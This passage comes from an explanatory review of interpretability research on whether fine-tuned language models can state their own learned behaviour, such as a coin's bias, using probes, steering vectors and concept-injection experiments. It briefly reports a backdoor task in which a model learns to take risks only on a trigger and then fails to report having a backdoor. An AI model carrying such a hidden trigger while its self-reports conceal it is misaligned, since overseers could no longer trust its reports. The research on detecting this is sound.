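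In a coin experiment, asking a model how often it prints heads could likewise change that rate, q. A model that always printed heads might start printing some tails when asked, and its answer of "70%" might then match its new q but not its old one. The experimenter can check this by measuring q with and without the question in an otherwise identical prompt. If the two rates differ, the experimenter should compare the model's answer with both.

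## Evidence from inside the network

A fine-tuned model's flips and its statements about the coin could depend on one internal state or, as with the stored descriptions discussed earlier, on two separate ones. The model could have the same q and s either way. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart only by changing the state behind the flips and checking whether the statement changes too.

A transformer processes text in layers. It keeps a long vector of numbers, h, for every token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) defines a linear probe as a direction w with the score w · h, which measures how far h points in that direction. A steering vector is a fixed vector that the experimenter adds to h while the model runs. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) uses "ablation" for setting part of the computation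 to zero or to an average, and "patching" for replacing it with the value from a run on different input.

A probe can show that h contains information about the coin, but not that the network uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a probe can be very accurate even when steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

### Fine-tuning as one added direction

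Wang and colleagues examined how fine-tuning changed the inside of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter whose output the network adds to its own. Two of their four tasks came from Betley and colleagues. In one, the model learns to always choose the risky (or the safe) option, and in the other, a backdoor version, it learns to take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The other two tasks came from *Connecting the Dots*. One was the named functions task, and in the other the model learns distances and directions from a city with a codename such as "City 12345" and has to work out which city it is. None of the tasks used coins or required the model to learn a rate.

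An adapter on a single layer did at least as well as adapters on every layer, except on the backdoor task. On the functions and cities tasks, the larger adapters produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, probably because they overfitted the training data.

The researchers then recorded the vector that the single-layer adapter added at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Almost every pair had an absolute value close to 1, so the adapter was adding nearly the same direction whatever the text was about.

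This result does not quite show that an adapter adds a constant vector, because cosine similarity ignores length and taking the absolute value ignores sign. An adapter could add a short vector at one token and a long one in the opposite direction at the next and still produce this result. For a coin, the vector's length could encode the size of the bias.

A stricter test adds a fixed vector to the original model. With a vector that Wang and colleagues extracted from the adapter for the function 3x + 2, the model could still answer some questions about the function, but less reliably than with the adapter. Vectors that they trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on every task except the backdoor task. In the function and city tasks, they added these vectors only at the codename.

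Bozoukov and colleagues got the self-description scores reported earlier with an even smaller change. Their adapter acted on one layer and had rank 1, which means that its output is

u(v · x),

where x is the input and u and v are trained vectors. It can only add multiples of u. It did about as well as a much larger adapter across the whole network, with a small gap on the hidden words. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) adds that a single steering vector recovers the full effect.

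The backdoor task is the exception, and it looks like another case of correct behaviour without a correct description. With either an adapter or a steering vector, Gemma responded to the trigger almost perfectly on new examples, but it did worse than before training on questions about whether it had a backdoor. Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the vector works through attention, by making the last token pick up risk-related information from the trigger. Such a mechanism could control when the model gambles without activating any concept of a backdoor. But since the adapters failed too, the result doesn't show that steering vectors in particular are too simple for the task.

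### Why a direction is easier to report than a value

Some direct evidence supports the earlier suggestion that fine-tuning moves the activations toward a concept the original model already represents. When Wang and colleagues converted the vector from a model trained to play safe into token scores, the top ten tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, though also "clarinet". But the top tokens for the Tokyo vector had no apparent connection to the city.

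For a coin, the added vector is αd, where d is its direction and α is its length. If the part of the network that generates flips applies weights w to h, the vector changes the log-odds of heads by α(w · d). If the part that answers "is this coin more likely to land heads?" applies different weights v to h, the vector changes the log-odds of "yes" by α(v · d). One vector can therefore shift both the flips and the answers. The fixed shift in the heads logit discussed earlier can't do this, because it is applied after the network has finished using h.

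Training on flips constrains only α(w · d), which has to be 0.847 for a 70% coin and 1.386 for an 80% coin if the model starts from even odds. This training does not constrain v · d. The model can name the favoured side as long as v · d has the right sign, but to name the right value, its question-answering part must respond to the vector as strongly as its flipping part does. If the question-answering part responds 25% less strongly, the 80% coin comes out at 74%, which the model would round to 0.7. If it responds 40% more strongly, the 70% coin comes out at 77%, which rounds to 0.8.

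The functions are a partial counterexample, because a single vector could encode 3x + 2, which is much more specific than "favours heads". But training pushes a model toward the exact function much harder than toward an exact rate. A model that learns 3x + 3 by mistake is wrong on every example, while one that assigns q = 0.75 to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time loses only 0.006 nats per flip compared with the best possible model.

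When Wang and colleagues trained a vector for the same function five times, the five vectors pointed in noticeably different directions. They also bore little resemblance to the vector one might expect, the difference between the activations for the function's real name and those for its codename. Two vectors with the same effect on the flips could therefore have different effects on the answers. This might partly explain why fine-tuned copies of one model can print similar flips but describe them differently.

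### Concepts planted in the activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed a model's internal state directly and asked the model about it. To get the vector to inject for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and named the right concept.

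Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the production models raised a false alarm across 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some variants trained to avoid refusals raised many false alarms, and models without post-training showed no net ability to detect injections.

To test whether injection simply makes a model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The share of yes answers did not rise. Random vectors led to successful reports less often (9 times in 100), even when the vectors were much longer. Success also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the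 injected concept.

These results are good evidence that a statement can depend on an internal state that the visible text doesn't reveal. Lindsey calls this grounding, meaning that the description would have been different if the state had been different. The coin reports discussed so far haven't passed that test. But in this task the model has to identify which concept is present, not how strongly, so a success is closer to naming the side a coin favours than to naming its rate.

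Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests a way to test access to q without asking for a number. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the "bread" vector in the activations before that word, with the text unchanged, the model accepted it as intentional. For a coin, an experimenter could insert "tails" into the reply of a model that nearly always prints heads and ask whether it meant to say that. If steering that lowered q made the model call "tails" an accident less often, with the text unchanged, its answers would depend on something close to q.

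### Information that doesn't reach the answer

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters had practically no ability to report changes to their own computation. While a model read an ordinary benchmark question, the experiment zeroed, scaled, replaced or added noise to part of its computation, or changed nothing in matched sham trials. The model then had to say whether anything had changed.

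The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real trial gets a stronger "changed" answer than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting half. Over 11,216 pairs of trials from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.5007, where chance is 0.5, with an upper bound of 0.15 percentage points on the advantage over chance. The other six models had only 10 to 88 pairs each, so their results are far less precise.

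On essentially every trial, Qwen's answer was that nothing had changed, while Mistral's was nearly always that something had. Linear probes on the same activations did much better, correctly classifying 46 of 48 held-out cases for Qwen and 36 of 48 for Mistral. In the deeper layers Ferrara tested, the probes made no mistakes. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report one kind of intervention, and it answered all 200 test trials correctly, including 100 with directions not used in training.

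Qwen's answer never varied, but its stated confidence partly distinguished real interventions from shams, averaging 0.62 after a real intervention and 0.86 after a sham (AUROC 0.647). The models always gave their most probable answer (temperature 0), so a small change in the probability of "yes" would not have shown in their answers. This is another reason to compute s from the probabilities of all the numerals.

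Ferrara's results don't contradict Lindsey's. Lindsey planted meaningful concepts in Claude Opus 4.1, a frontier model. Ferrara tested small models, and most of the interventions had no meaning that a model could name. It's unsurprising that a probe can find a disturbance the experimenter has just introduced, and the network may have no use for that information. But a model that prints flips at the right rate has to use the coin's bias, so Ferrara's null result is only weak evidence that models can't report q. It does show that even if a probe finds the bias, we can't conclude that the model can state it.

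### Good predictions without the underlying law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts a process well has learned the law behind it. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. A simple method given the true masses, distances and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

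Their main tool, the inductive-bias probe, is a training experiment and not a linear probe. One version uses a walker on a line of five positions, where the model reads a list of moves (left, right or stay) that determines where the walker is. The test works as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, so that all lists of moves ending at the same position share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled lists and have it label new ones.
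3. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels.

If the model organises what it has read by position, it should give two lists that end at the same position the same label every time. Lists that end at different positions should often get different labels. Vafa and colleagues turned this into two scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. They ran the same test on the board game Othello, with the arrangement of the board as the state. These are the transformer's scores:

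| | Same state, same label | Different state, different label |
|---|---|---|
| Line, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line, after training on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, untrained network | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, after training on moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

After training, the model's top prediction was a legal move nearly every time in both settings, but it was poor at grouping lists by state. It tended to merge states that allow the same next moves, such as the three inner positions on the line.

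Learning to predict Othello moves evidently did teach the transformer a good deal that was useful for questions about the board. When the researchers trained models to say which colour had more pieces, the transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started untrained. All these networks were also small and had been trained only on orbits or moves. Vafa and colleagues did give a forces task to three chat models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces.

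If a model only samples, accurate flips don't guarantee that it represents the bias in a form other tasks can use. Coins with a 70% and an 80% chance of heads have the same possible outcomes, so a model that groups coins by what can happen next would treat the two as the same except when flipping them.

An experimenter could run the inductive-bias probe on coins. Suppose a model has learned 40 named coins, ten each with biases of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The experimenter would give each bias a random label, fine-tune a copy of the model on half of the coins, and see how the copy labels the rest. If the copy separated 0.2 from 0.8 but not 0.7 from 0.8, it would have a usable representation of which side a coin favors but not of how strongly. The copy wouldn't have to produce a numeral, so a failure couldn't come from trouble stating the bias.

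### Moving q and reading s

None of these experiments changes a model's flip rate and then asks for the coin's bias. With an open model that has learned a set of named coins, the test could go as follows:

1. Measure q and s for every coin in separate prompts. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probability of heads over 50 wordings of the result, which keeps one odd phrasing from deciding the outcome.
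2. Find a vector that changes q when added at the coin's name, for example by training it on flips, as Wang and colleagues did for functions. Use only flips to choose it, and never the model's statements.
3. Check that it also works in formats where the model prints "success" or "Yes", which rules out a vector that only favours the letter H.
4. Add the same vector, at the same length and layer, at the coin's name in a prompt that asks for the bias, and read s.

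The matching amount is easiest to define in log-odds. If q moves from q₀ to q₁ and s from s₀ to s₁, let

β = [logit(s₁) − logit(s₀)]/[logit(q₁) − logit(q₀)], with logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)).

If steering raises q from 0.70 to 0.80 and s rises by the same amount, from 0.70 to 0.80, β is 1. If s stays at 0.70, β is 0, and the statement doesn't depend on the part of the state that the vector changed. If s rises to 0.74, β is 0.37. The experimenter should use several lengths of the vector in both directions, because if the model represents only which side is favoured, s would jump between two or three values instead of moving smoothly.

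Some of the change in s could come from disturbing the network in general. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that steering along a probe's direction changed yes-or-no answers more than steering at right angles to it, but that steering at right angles still had a non-negligible effect. The coin test therefore needs random vectors for comparison, and Ferrara argues that these should match the real vector in how much they disturb the output, not just in length. The experimenter should also ask the model about a different coin and an unrelated percentage. If those answers rise too, the vector is probably making all numbers larger.

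A second check is ablation, which replaces the component of h along the vector with its average over all the coins. This should bring the coins' q values closer together. If it does and s still differs correctly from coin to coin, the model has a description stored somewhere else. If q doesn't change, we can't conclude anything about s from the ablation, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part.

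A β near 0 could also mean the test is too insensitive. To check, the experimenter could repeat the test on a copy of the model trained to state its own flip rates, as Pres and colleagues did. The trained copy would serve the same purpose as Ferrara's fine-tuned Qwen.

The choice of vector also matters, because the vectors that changed self-descriptions in the risk-taking study had no clear effect on behaviour. The experimenter should therefore also run the coin test in reverse, using a vector chosen to shift s and checking whether q also shifts.

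A single shared state can give a β other than 1. In the proposed runs with halved logits, an 80% coin produces a q of 0.94. If the network represents the coin correctly but doubles the log-odds when printing flips, the model would state 0.80, and steering would move s by half as much as q, for a β of 0.5. If it stated 0.80 with a β of 0, the stated value would be stored separately from the one that drives the flips. If it stated 0.94 with a β of 1, its statement would follow its own flip rate. The same measurements on a model that overshoots without halved logits, as GPT-3.5 did, would show whether it had learned the wrong bias or had learned the right one and exaggerated it when printing flips.
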